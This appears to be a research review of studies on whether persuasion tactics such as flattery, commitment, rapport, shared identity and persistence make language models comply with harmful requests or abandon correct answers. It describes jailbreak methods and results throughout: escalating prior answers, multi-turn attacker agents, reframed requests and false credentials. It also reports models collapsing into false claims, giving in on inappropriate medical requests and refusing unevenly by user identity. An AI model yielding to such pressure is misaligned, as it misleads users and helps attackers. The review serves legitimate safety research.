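The liking pair from 2026 is one of the cleaner comparisons in either study. The control prompt mentioned that the model had discussed similar chemistry before, and the treatment prompt praised how clearly it explained such chemistry. Both implied that the model had answered similar questions, so the main difference between them is the praise. The 7-point effect is probably the two studies' best estimate of how much one sentence of flattery adds to compliance.

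That small average could combine opposite effects, because praise might have made some answers more likely and prompted firmer refusals elsewhere. Meincke and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, and one model wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up".

In the unity pair, the model played a chemistry student, and either the student's sister or a stranger asked for the instructions. The prompts were otherwise almost identical, so the researchers can be fairly confident that the relationship caused the 22-point difference. The difference was larger for one of the drugs, where Knowledge at Wharton reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with the stranger 6% of the time and with the sister 66% of the time.

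The difference could come from distrust of the stranger as much as from favouring the sister, because it would be odd for a stranger to walk up and ask how to make a controlled drug. A classmate or neighbour would have been a more neutral control.

The authority condition helps a little here because it used a similar scene, in which either a stranger or a famous scientist asked the question. The stranger got an answer 25% of the time, close to the stranger's 23% in the unity condition. The scientist got an answer 35% of the time, compared with 45% for the sister in the unity condition. If the models had only been reacting to the stranger, the scientist and the sister should have done about equally well. The sister's extra 10 points suggest that family ties matter too, although a famous scientist appearing in a student's day is also strange.

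The experiment is also limited because the sister belongs to an imaginary student's family, not to a group that the user and the model share. It shows that a model's answers follow human norms about family when it plays a human character, but not whether the model treats a user as a member of its own group. The 2025 prompts came closer to an in-group appeal because they described the model itself as family, but they also included the compliment about understanding the user. Experiments that assign models and users to the same labelled group test in-group appeals more directly.

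Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro told Dolan that models were more likely to do something when the prompt cited a survey of people in favour of it, while a survey of AIs had no effect. They gave no figures, so this is more a lead for further research than a result.

### Is commitment an example to copy?

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies, but its control was the poorest match. The treatment conversation began with an easier request of the same kind and the model's answer, while the control had no earlier exchange. The two therefore differed in length and subject matter, and only the treatment showed the model doing almost exactly what the user would ask for next.

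Once a model has given one complete answer, a second is a natural continuation of the conversation, whether or not the model has anything like a wish to be consistent. Meincke and colleagues' results are what one would expect either if the model were following the example of its first answer or if it had learned the human habit of keeping to a commitment.

The best evidence on the effect of an earlier exchange alone comes from an independent experiment, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). Jordan asked nine models for 60 mildly contentious opinions, each requiring the model to single out a real institution for criticism. In one condition, the user first asked a harmless factual question on the same topic, which the model answered. This lowered compliance with the later request on all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points.

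The nine models included the same version of GPT-5 mini that Meincke and colleagues used. Its compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5% after the harmless question, whereas Jordan reports that it rose from 32.7% to 65.8% in the Wharton commitment condition. The requests were very different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they make it unlikely that just any friendly or successful exchange would have produced the commitment effect. The earlier answer probably has to resemble the one the user wants next.

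In Meincke and colleagues' reciprocity prompts, the user supplied instructions for making a related substance before asking about the regulated drug. Compliance was only 24% when the user had photographed the instructions and 31% when the user had written them out by hand. It was 83% in the commitment condition, where the model explained a related substance first, and the published examples use the same substance in both conditions. Similar chemistry in the conversation is therefore not enough to produce the higher rate, and it seems to matter that the earlier text appears as the model's own answer.

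Copying and commitment are both still possible explanations. An experiment could separate them by showing the model the same earlier question and answer as a conversation between another user and another assistant. Compliance should rise nearly as much if the model is copying an example, but much less if the effect depends on consistency with its own past conduct.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about an experiment in which GPT-4o seemed to adjust its opinions to fit what it had previously written. Critics attributed the shift to the text already in the conversation. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) presented new data against that explanation in *Reply to Cummins et al*. They also stressed that they were describing humanlike behaviour, not claiming that the model is sentient.

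For safety, the distinction may not matter much. An attacker who gets harmful instructions after an easier question has succeeded either way.

### Can the seven principles be ranked?

Meincke and colleagues warn against using either study to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle. In 2025 they also adjusted the prompts separately for each principle to avoid compliance rates near 0% or 100%. This made effects easier to detect, but it meant the principles were not tested under the same conditions.

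The study tested each principle with only one pair of prompts, adapted to each drug. Each rate in the 2026 table averages 9,000 conversations, which keeps random error to about one point. The study therefore estimates the effect of one compliment precisely but provides much less information about compliments in general. A better general estimate would need more compliments, such as 50 different ones, rather than more repetitions of the same one.

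The middle of the ranking changed between the two studies. Authority raised compliance by an average of about 66 points in 2025, ranking second, and by 10 points in 2026, ranking fourth. Social proof rose from fifth to third. Commitment ranked first in both studies, and liking and reciprocity took the last two places.

Even commitment's first-place ranking depends on the format. When Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues rewrote requests as single persuasive messages, commitment ranked fifth or sixth on all six models they tested. A single message can mention an earlier commitment, but the model hasn't answered an earlier request.

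Two of the 2026 conditions also represent their principles poorly. The social proof control already described the chemistry as a common topic in university courses, and the treatment added that students often look for different approaches. Both prompts therefore contained some social proof and an innocent academic purpose, which may explain why the control had the highest compliance rate of all. The 19-point difference measures the effect of adding more social proof to a prompt that already had some.

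The scarcity prompts presented the request as a structured message to a computer system, and only the treatment version suggested that time was short. Compliance was 54% with the control version. These prompts look more like a technical jailbreak with a social cue added than a persuasion attack in ordinary language.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance fell sharply when newer models detected a persuasion tactic, so the researchers had to make cues such as the time pressure less obvious. The effects in the 2026 table therefore come from prompts that experts designed to be subtle. Clumsy flattery might have a smaller effect or even backfire.

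### Do other influence techniques work across models?

As of December 2026, neither Wharton study appears to have a published direct replication or a formal reply. Jordan provides the closest independent test, using the door-in-the-face technique. The user makes a large request that the model is expected to refuse, then retreats to a smaller one. Refusing the large request makes people more likely to accept the smaller one, possibly because they feel they should return the concession.

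Jordan's larger requests were for a ranking of every institution in a category, stated as objective fact, with an insult for anyone who disagreed. The smaller request was for a single opinion. Each of the 60 pairs ran ten times on each model, and an answer counted as compliance only if two grading models from other companies agreed.

The technique raised compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 but reduced it from 24.7% to 1.7% on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four of the five Anthropic models became more compliant. The fifth became less compliant, as did the largest models from OpenAI and Google. GPT-5 mini rose from 46.0% to 51.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

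Meincke and colleagues concluded from their consistent results that susceptibility to persuasion is a general property of language models. Jordan's results are a reason to be careful with that conclusion, because they show that a well-established human technique can help with one model and backfire on another. They don't refute the Wharton findings, since they concern a different technique and far less harmful requests. The three Wharton models are also small members of their families, and the larger ones may well respond differently.

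The choice of control also mattered in Jordan's experiment. Door-in-the-face raised GPT-5 mini's compliance by about 5 points compared with asking directly, but by about 40 points compared with asking after a harmless question, because the harmless question itself had sharply lowered compliance. For five of the nine models, using the harmless-question conversation as the baseline would have changed the overall conclusion.

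Jordan also found that changing what the user asked for could almost eliminate refusals. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused, and had each one rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the 265 on all four attempts. None of these requests came from the clearly harmful set, and many of the explanations were probably fine to give. But if a persuasive prompt even slightly changes the kind of answer the user wants, that change could easily outweigh a 7-point effect of praise.

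## How much do flattery and rapport add?

A single compliment appears to have a small effect. In the cleanest comparison so far, from Meincke and colleagues' 2026 study, one sentence of praise raised compliance by 7 percentage points. No comparable figure seems to exist for rapport. Many successful attacks are long, friendly conversations, but they also involve false excuses, gradually escalating requests and many attempts. Experiments have rarely varied the friendliness by itself.

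### Can flattery change what a model says is true?

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, compared flattery with ten other strategies for changing a model's factual answers. They did not test refusals. One model, using an assigned strategy, wrote a long paragraph to convince another of something false, such as that Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). The researchers then checked whether the second model gave the false answer. They used 1,919 facts and four models, each of which played both persuader and listener.

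The table shows how often the listener accepted the false fact. The GPT-4o figures are averages calculated from the paper's results for four subject areas.

| Model | No assigned strategy | Flattery | Best strategy | Flattery's rank out of 11 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 20.8% | 41.6% (scarcity) | 9th |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.4% | 34.1% | 55.3% (repetition) | 11th |
| Falcon 3 7B | 68.1% | 65.5% | 76.1% (fluency) | 8th |
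| GPT-4o | about 19% | about 7% | about 30% (fluency) | 11th |

Flattery did worse than assigning no strategy on all four models. Ju and colleagues call this a catastrophic failure, which is fair for GPT-4o but an exaggeration for Falcon, where the difference was under 3 points. The most reliable strategy was fluency, stating the claim in clear, rhythmic and memorable language.

The baseline messages already contained a lot of flattery, so these results don't show that adding a compliment makes a message less persuasive. When the persuaders could use any strategy, GPT-4o classified 26% of Qwen's messages and 29% of Falcon's as flattery, more than any other strategy. The experiment therefore compared messages built around flattery with a mix of messages that included some flattery. A paragraph full of praise probably also has less room for reasons to believe the false fact.

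Some of the flattery may have been badly written. The researchers later trained three of the models to prefer messages that had worked. Llama's success rate with flattery rose from 20.8% to 33.5%, slightly above the 30.2% it achieved after training when it was assigned no strategy. How well Llama writes flattery evidently matters, but Qwen's success rate with flattery stayed low after training, at 32.6%.

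The results are compatible with the small positive effect of praise on compliance. Praise might be enough to change whether a model answers a borderline request, but a model that knows where Roth worked needs a reason to change its answer, and praise doesn't provide one.

### Friendly conversations between attacking and target models

The largest experiment on friendly multi-turn attacks used AI models as the attackers. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models try to get harmful answers from nine target models. The attackers could plan privately before each message. For each of 70 harmful requests, every attacker had a ten-turn conversation with every target, for a total of 25,200 messages. Three models graded the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

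At least one conversation reached the maximum score on 68 of the 70 requests, which the paper reports as a 97% success rate. But each request had 36 conversations, one for every pairing of attacker and target, so many attempts again produced a high figure. Individual answers reached the maximum much less often, at 7.9% for cybercrime, the most successful category, and 2.3% for drugs.

Flattery or rapport-building appeared in 84.75% of the attackers' messages, more than any other tactic. Educational or research framing appeared in 68.56%, and hypothetical situations in 65.67%.

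The 84.75% figure measures how often the attackers used flattery and rapport, not how much either contributed. If the attackers had begun every message with "hello", greetings would have appeared in every successful attack without necessarily helping any of them. The attackers' tactics were also largely ones that Hagendorff and colleagues had suggested to them, so they didn't discover friendliness by trial and error.

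Qwen3 235B mostly failed as an attacker, but it must still have used flattery or rapport often. It got a maximum-score answer on only 12.86% of the requests, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1, the best attacker. Each attacker sent a quarter of the messages, so even if every message without flattery or rapport came from Qwen3, at least 39% of Qwen3's messages contained one or the other. The researchers attribute its failures mainly to its tendency to reveal its tactics to the target.

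Most friendly messages also contained something else that could have worked. Since 84.75% of messages used flattery or rapport and 68.56% used an educational or research framing, the two must have appeared together in at least

$$84.75 + 68.56 - 100 \approx 53\%$$

of messages. Nothing in the experiment separates the effect of the friendliness from that of the claimed purpose.

The labels are also a poor measure of rapport. They put flattery and rapport in one category, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each message in isolation. Rapport develops over several turns, so a model that sees one message at a time can recognise a friendly tone but can't tell whether trust has built up.

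### What did the controls rule out?

Hagendorff and colleagues ran several comparisons, but none removed only the flattery. They first put the 70 requests to the target models directly. Every model averaged below 0.6 out of 5, and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of maximum scores, at 4.28%. The conversations obtained far more harmful help than a single plain request, but they also gave the attackers many more chances.

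In another comparison, the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in private before answering. It had the same instructions as the other attackers, but only 4 of the 900 answers it obtained reached the maximum score. Suggesting friendly tactics to the attacker was therefore not enough for a successful attack, and the ability to plan seems to have mattered a great deal.

The reasoning models also appeared to fail when the researchers gave them only a brief order. This was the closest the experiment came to removing flattery, but the researchers removed all the other guidance too. A better test would keep that guidance, ask the attackers to stay neutral in tone, and check that they did.

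### The same attackers, very different targets

Results varied widely by target model. Across the four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximum-score answer on 2.86% of the requests (2 of 70), while DeepSeek-V3 did so on 90% (63 of 70). An earlier version, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), gives 95% confidence intervals of about 1% to 10% for Claude and 81% to 95% for DeepSeek, so chance can't explain the gap.

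When asked directly, Claude and DeepSeek had similar average harm scores, 0.46 and 0.52. During the conversations, Claude refused in about 50% of its answers and DeepSeek in about 4%, so the models' refusals of direct requests were a poor guide to how often they refused under pressure.

The same four attackers targeted both models, so the attackers' general tendency to flatter can't explain the difference. The results don't show whether Claude resisted the friendliness, recognised the harmful purpose behind it or refused earlier in the conversation. All nine target models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

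Mindgard's more recent *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a conversation of about 25 turns in which a tester obtained dangerous instructions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by combining praise with deception and other pressure. Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing, ran no comparison conversation without the praise, so the demonstration can't show whether flattery made the difference.

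### Does the tactic matter, or only persistence?

A user who builds rapport is usually also persistent. Each new turn gives the model another chance to comply, whether or not the user has been pleasant. If persistence accounts for most of the success, different tactics should succeed at about the same rate in conversations of equal length.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found roughly that pattern in simulated emergency medicine. Nineteen models played a doctor, with instructions to be empathetic and follow clinical guidelines. Gemini 2.5 Flash played a patient who wanted something the guidelines advised against: opioids for back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. The patient used one of five tactics and kept asking over ten exchanges. Five runs of each combination of model, request and tactic produced 1,425 conversations.

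| Patient's tactic | Doctor agreed |
|---|---:|
| Citing supposed studies | 39.3% |
| Expressing fear | 36.1% |
| Citing friends or other doctors | 35.8% |
| Insisting and challenging the doctor | 35.4% |
| Treating the treatment as already decided | 35.1% |

None of the ten comparisons between tactics was statistically significant. Simply insisting worked about as well as expressing fear or citing studies. The model mattered much more, with rates of giving in that ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 Mini to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Two physicians who reviewed 95 of the conversations almost always agreed with the model judges about whether the doctor had given in.

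This is weaker evidence for the effect of persistence than it seems, because every patient persisted. Some models might have agreed at the first request, and without a patient who asked once and accepted the answer, we can't tell how much the pressure added. The experiment also didn't test a friendly version of the tactics, so it provides little evidence about the effect of liking.

The experiment could also easily have missed an effect as small as the 7 points from praise. With 285 conversations per tactic, the margin of error on the difference between two tactics is roughly 8 points if the conversations are independent. The averages also hide some variation between requests. Fear succeeded in 50.5% of the CT conversations but only 22.1% of the opioid conversations, while citing studies succeeded in about 35% to 42% of conversations in each of the three scenarios.

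### What do more turns of pressure do?

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) followed disagreements for up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played a stubborn user who sincerely held a mistaken belief. The belief was a factual error in 100 conversations per target model and a stereotype in another 100. The user adapted each message to the target's last reply, choosing from 23 fallacious tactics or plain disagreement. A conversation counted as a collapse if the target asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

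| Target model | Factual error, 5 turns | Factual error, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

In 2% to 8% of the cases included in the factual figures, the target didn't state the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge. A human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample of 100 replies, half of them judged collapses, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

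A short test would have missed many of these failures. GPT-5.6 Terra didn't collapse on any of the 100 stereotypes in the first five turns, but it collapsed on 10 of them in the next five. The rising totals don't prove that a model becomes more likely to collapse as pressure continues. Each conversation ended at the first collapse, so the cumulative rate could only rise or stay level, even if every turn carried the same risk.

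The risk of collapse per turn often fell as the conversations went on. On factual errors, Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed in 42 of 100 conversations within five turns and in 20 of the other 58 by turn 10. It collapsed in only 4 of the 30 that remained after turn 15 by the end of turn 25. This is probably because the model gave up its weakest positions early, leaving those it could defend better. Hagendorff and colleagues likewise found that their attacks were no more successful in conversations longer than ten turns.

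### Evidence that the content of the pressure matters

Tang and colleagues also varied the pressure on DeepSeek V4 Pro while keeping the number of turns the same, using the 100 factual errors. After five turns, the full set of tactics had produced collapse in 50% of conversations. Limiting the user to four tactics reduced this to 33%, and replacing the adaptive user with fixed messages reduced it to 20%. The content of the user's messages therefore matters as well as their number.

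Replies weakened most often after emotional appeals. The judge rated how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 0 to 4. This rating fell after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 25.6% of appeals to credibility, 21.6% of plain disagreements and 20.0% of logical fallacies.

Most of the difference came from particular emotions. On factual errors, the rating fell after 80.3% of appeals to pity and 72.0% of angry messages, but after 36.4% of appeals to fear. On stereotypes, it fell slightly less often after appeals to fear (18.8%) than after plain disagreement (20.3%). This may help explain why fear had no special advantage in Peng and colleagues' medical conversations, where it was the only openly emotional tactic.

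None of the SPINE tactics was flattery. The closest was an appeal to positive emotion, which presented the false belief as the nicer or more hopeful view. It worked better than plain disagreement on factual errors, where the rating fell after 38.5% of messages compared with 24.5%, but worse on stereotypes, where the figures were 13.7% and 20.3%.

These rates are associations, because the simulated user chose its tactic after reading the conversation. It might have appealed to pity mainly when the target already seemed close to giving way. A lower rating could also mean that the model became gentler with a hurt user without conceding anything, because a reply that firmly rejected the false belief scored 4 and one that politely held to the facts scored 3.

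When models collapsed, their written reasoning often still contained the correct position. Tang and colleagues found it in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed in four models that expose their reasoning, depending on the model and the kind of belief.

### Persistence can also backfire

When an attacker keeps going after a refusal, the refusal stays in the conversation. Jordan tested the effect of this in the experiment where a user retreats from a large request to a smaller one. In an additional condition, the large request was about an unrelated topic. The model usually refused it, and the user then made the same smaller request as before.

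Compared with asking directly, this unrelated refusal raised compliance on only two of the nine models, Claude Opus 5 (by 16.8 points) and Claude Opus 4.5 (by 10.7). It significantly lowered compliance on five others, by 11.8 to 30.5 points. A related large request produced higher compliance than an unrelated one on all nine models, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, so the content of the earlier turn mattered again.

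Jordan also tried the technique on 399 combinations of model and request, using requests from public safety tests that models sometimes refused but none from the clearly harmful set. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points, although it had gained 36.5 on the mild opinion questions. Retreating from a larger request evidently doesn't work on refusals in general.

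These results suggest one way that rapport could help even if the model doesn't respond to friendliness. A friendly attacker usually begins with harmless questions and avoids an early refusal, so the conversation contains mostly helpful answers, while a blunt attacker's may contain mostly refusals. If that is the explanation, an equally careful attacker with a cold manner should do just as well.

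### How could an experiment isolate rapport?

Researchers could test the effect of rapport by asking a model the same harmless questions in a friendly or a neutral conversation, then ending both with the same request, one the model normally refuses. The user would add thanks, warmth and personal interest to the friendly conversation, and remarks of similar length with no warmth to the neutral one. A grader who saw only the final request and the answer would judge whether the model complied.

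Earlier experiments have used the necessary controls, though for other purposes. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) asked the same questions in the same order, separately varying whether the wording was warm or restrained and whether the model could see the earlier exchanges. It ran 200 sessions, 25 for each combination of conditions, but counted recurring motifs in the answers, not refusals. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) controlled for length by replacing a model's earlier replies with neutral text, repeated to match the original word count.

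A friendly user will tend to get friendlier replies from the model, and those replies may add to the effect of rapport. To isolate the effect of the user's warmth, researchers could write the model's earlier replies in advance and use the same ones in both versions of the conversation. They could also let the model reply freely, which would include any effect of its own growing friendliness. Comparing results from the two methods would show whether the effect of rapport depends on the model becoming friendlier too.

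The experiment should also include the request with no earlier conversation. Jordan found that a single harmless question could lower compliance, so a friendly history might produce more compliance than a neutral one but less than asking directly. A second pair of friendly and neutral histories, on a subject unrelated to the request, would show whether friendliness raises compliance when the model hasn't already been answering similar questions.

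Detecting an effect as small as that of one compliment would take a fairly large sample. If compliance were 19% after neutral conversations and 26% after friendly ones, researchers would need about 550 independent conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. As with compliments, dozens of different scripts, each repeated a few times, would give a better estimate than one script repeated 550 times.

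## Do appeals to a shared identity work on models?

An in-group appeal can take three forms, which may work for different reasons. Users can set up a role-play in which the model's character is related to them, like the sister in Meincke and colleagues' 2026 study. They can also state their own identity, such as a political allegiance, that might make the model more willing to help. Or they can name a group that supposedly includes the model, for example by posing as a fellow AI.

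Researchers have tested whether family ties in role-play and users' stated identities affect refusals. For groups that include the model, nearly all the evidence concerns other behaviour, such as whether a model copies its group's wrong answers or gives its group more points in a game. The closest test on refusals is the 2025 Wharton prompt that called GPT-4o mini family, but it also complimented the model. Appeals to unity ranked first on DeepSeek-R1 in Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues' study, but their rewrites changed much more than the appeal. No published experiment seems to have tested whether claiming to be a fellow AI gets a user more harmful answers.

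### Football fans and refusals in GPT-3.5

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested whether GPT-3.5's refusals depended on who was asking. Each conversation opened with a short biography of the user, followed by a request that the model refused for some users but not others. GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies, five for each identity, so they reflected its own associations with conservatives, women or fans of a particular team. The requests were for political arguments or policies, or for information restricted by OpenAI's terms of service. The experiments involved more than 225,000 requests, and GPT-4o classified the answers as refusals or not.

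The table shows how often GPT-3.5 refused the political requests.

| Request | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 refused more often when the user seemed likely to disagree with the position they were asking for. Overall, it refused conservatives and liberals at similar rates, averaging 56% and 58% across 30 requests of each kind. This looks more like sycophancy than unity, since nothing suggested that the model belonged to the user's group.

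The restricted requests are closer to what a persuasion attack would target. Users' political identity didn't significantly change GPT-3.5's average refusal rate for these requests, but it did change which ones the model refused. Age, ethnicity and gender did affect the average. The model refused women more often than men and Asian-American users more often than other ethnic groups, and it refused the oldest users least.

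These demographic differences are limited evidence because refusal rates for restricted information also differed significantly when Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group. Each identity had only five biographies, so incidental details could account for some of the apparent effect of age or gender. The political result is more reliable because refusal rates for political requests did not differ significantly between two sets for the same group.

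Even a user's support for an American football team changed how often GPT-3.5 refused requests. It refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, by 5% for restricted information, 7% for right-leaning requests and 10% for left-leaning ones. Singling out the most-refused of 32 fan groups makes the gap look larger, but Chargers fans had the highest refusal rate on all three kinds of request. GPT-3.5 also tended to treat fans of teams with conservative supporters more like declared conservatives, with a moderate correlation of 0.42.

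### Does identity still matter in newer models?

No one appears to have repeated the restricted-information test on a current model. Two studies from September 2026 measured how refusals varied with the user's identity, but only on questions of political opinion, where refusing means declining to take a position.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. The users revealed their views over several turns, asked the model for its own position and then pressed twice for a direct answer. An answer that set out both sides without choosing counted as a refusal.

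On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users (35%), but refused in 97% of its answers to everyone else. Some of the positions it took were liberal, so it wasn't simply agreeing with the conservatives. Three other models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2, refused conservatives slightly more often than liberals. Grok 4.3 showed no trend, and Gemma 4 refused every time. Claude didn't show the same pattern on Catalan independence, where it refused in 96% of answers, whatever the user's views.

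The other study, *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), put a one-off user biography before questions from national election surveys. Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 25.5% of the questions when the user was described as conservative, 16.2% when liberal and 11.9% when ideologically neutral. For Llama 4 Scout, the rates were 13.5%, 3.1% and 7.0%. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of questions overall, and no part of the biography changed its rate by more than 5 percentage points. Most of the open-weight models refused less than 1%.

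Haiku 5.5 refused conservatives more often than liberals, while Opus 4.8 refused strong conservatives less often on abortion. These results don't contradict each other, because the models, questions and formats all differed. But they make it unlikely that appealing to any one identity would reduce refusals across Claude models, let alone all models.

Neither newer study directly retests the pattern in GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues had users ask for an argument on a particular side, which could match or conflict with the user's politics. Both newer studies used the same questions for every user.

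Other work suggests that identity often has a limited effect on refusals. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates users' disclosed identities from their stated opinions and reports that political refusals were rare throughout. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measures how often models refuse harmless requests when the prompt includes a demographic persona. Refusal rates depended most on the model, then on the task, and then on the persona. Newer model families generally refused fewer of these requests, although newer Gemma models refused more.

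### Do models follow other AIs more than humans?

The most direct evidence on the "fellow AI" idea comes from an experiment on conformity, the tendency to go along with a majority. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, including line comparisons, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model also saw the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The researchers measured how often the model switched from the answer it gave alone to the majority's.

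In the AI version, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant in a study with other AI assistants and humans. The seven wrong answers came either all from AIs or all from humans. Other versions divided participants by model family or into arbitrary blue and green groups. With no group labels, models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

| Groups | Majority from the model's group | Majority from the other group |
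|---|---:|---:|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

On average, sharing a group with the majority raised models' conformity by 3.5 points over the baseline without group labels. Soffer and colleagues compare this with a 1990 human experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another group. The tasks and settings differed, but the effect in models is much smaller.

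The unlabelled baseline's prompt never mentions groups, so it isn't a fully matched control. The table's two columns are a better comparison, because their prompts differ only in which group the majority belongs to. By this measure, a shared group has an average effect of about 9 points, mostly because models discount the other group rather than follow their own more.

With AIs and humans, the difference was only 5.6 points, and conformity to a human majority wasn't significantly below the baseline. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may already assume unlabelled participants are human, or that training rewards deference to people. Models might also take the "AI assistant" label as a sign that the participant is good at exam questions. That could explain some of the preference for AIs, but not the effect of blue and green labels, which are unrelated to ability.

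A label that did suggest reliability had a larger effect. Conformity was 19.6% when the prompt described the majority, but not the model, as safety-aligned, and 6.2% when the majority lacked that label. Attackers may therefore gain more from falsely claiming a credential than from claiming to belong to the model's group, at least when they want the model to accept a wrong answer.

Asking the models to reason step by step halved baseline conformity, to 6.7%. A majority from the model's own group then raised it to only 8.1%, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. This result is encouraging for factual questions, where reasoning helps a model find the right answer for itself. Refusals may be different, because a model can't calculate whether to refuse the way it can solve a logic puzzle. The models in the 2026 Wharton study reasoned before answering, and they still complied more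 with the sister than with the stranger.

### Similar characters and wrong answers

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found a similar preference when personality and background defined the group. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B fictional personas, then showed each model the answers of two other characters, one with a similar persona and one with a very different persona. In the main test, both characters argued for wrong answers, and the researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own.

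All three models adopted the similar character's wrong answer more often. This effect grew as the personas became more alike, and it almost disappeared when the researchers removed the persona descriptions but kept the answers. When the dissimilar character was right and the similar one was wrong, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 usually did not adopt the correct answer.

The effect was also stronger on subjects where GPT-4o was usually less accurate, with a correlation of −0.70 between its accuracy and its preference for the similar character across 57 subjects. Identity may matter most when the model is uncertain, and it could also have more influence on requests that the model refuses only some of the time.

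This experiment is closer to the Wharton role-play than to a "fellow AI" appeal. A model playing a retired teacher might favour another retired teacher because that suits the character, so the result doesn't show that the model treats itself as part of a group.

### Sharing points between arbitrary groups

People favour their own group even when an experimenter assigns the groups arbitrarily, and several studies report the same of language models. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, examined whether the models' favouritism comes from the group label itself or from what they have seen their group do.

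A typical society had eight agents, all copies of the same model, divided into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log recorded who had given what to whom. Chen then had each agent make a series of separate decisions, showing or hiding the group labels and the log.

Favouritism, $F$, is the number of points for the member of the agent's own group minus the number for the outsider. An 8–2 split therefore gives $F = 6$. To measure the effect of the label alone, Chen compared decisions without any history:

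$$\text{label effect} = F_{\text{labels shown}} - F_{\text{labels hidden}}.$$

In the free version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points. In the costly version, it could keep as many as it liked, so giving points away left it with fewer. Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in the free version. Their median effect fell from about 6 points in the free version to about 2 in the costly one.

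Chen concludes that the label effect is large mostly because agents lose nothing by giving points away. That is partly right, but the label effect also shrinks automatically when an agent gives away fewer points. In one set of tests where giving reduced its own total, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four points, and its label effect was about 2.6. If it split points evenly with the labels hidden, it would have given roughly 4.3 points to its own group and 1.7 to the other. Its own group would still have received about 72% of the points given away, compared with about 81% when giving did not reduce its total. Its preference for its own group may therefore have weakened much less than the drop in the label effect suggests.

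In the costly version, the group's history had a larger effect than the label, adding about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 models. Some of this increase could also be arithmetic, because most models gave away more points once they had a history. But that can't explain the result of a further experiment Chen ran.

For this experiment, Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones. In one script, each group had favoured itself; in another, everyone had split evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group had favoured the other group. The table shows six of the models in the costly version, with the label effect for comparison.

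| Model | Label effect | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

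All 18 models gave more to the other group when they had seen their own group do so. Copying explains this reversal much better than a fixed loyalty to the label, which would not produce it. The agents probably copied the behaviour in the log, using the labels to tell whose behaviour to copy and towards whom.

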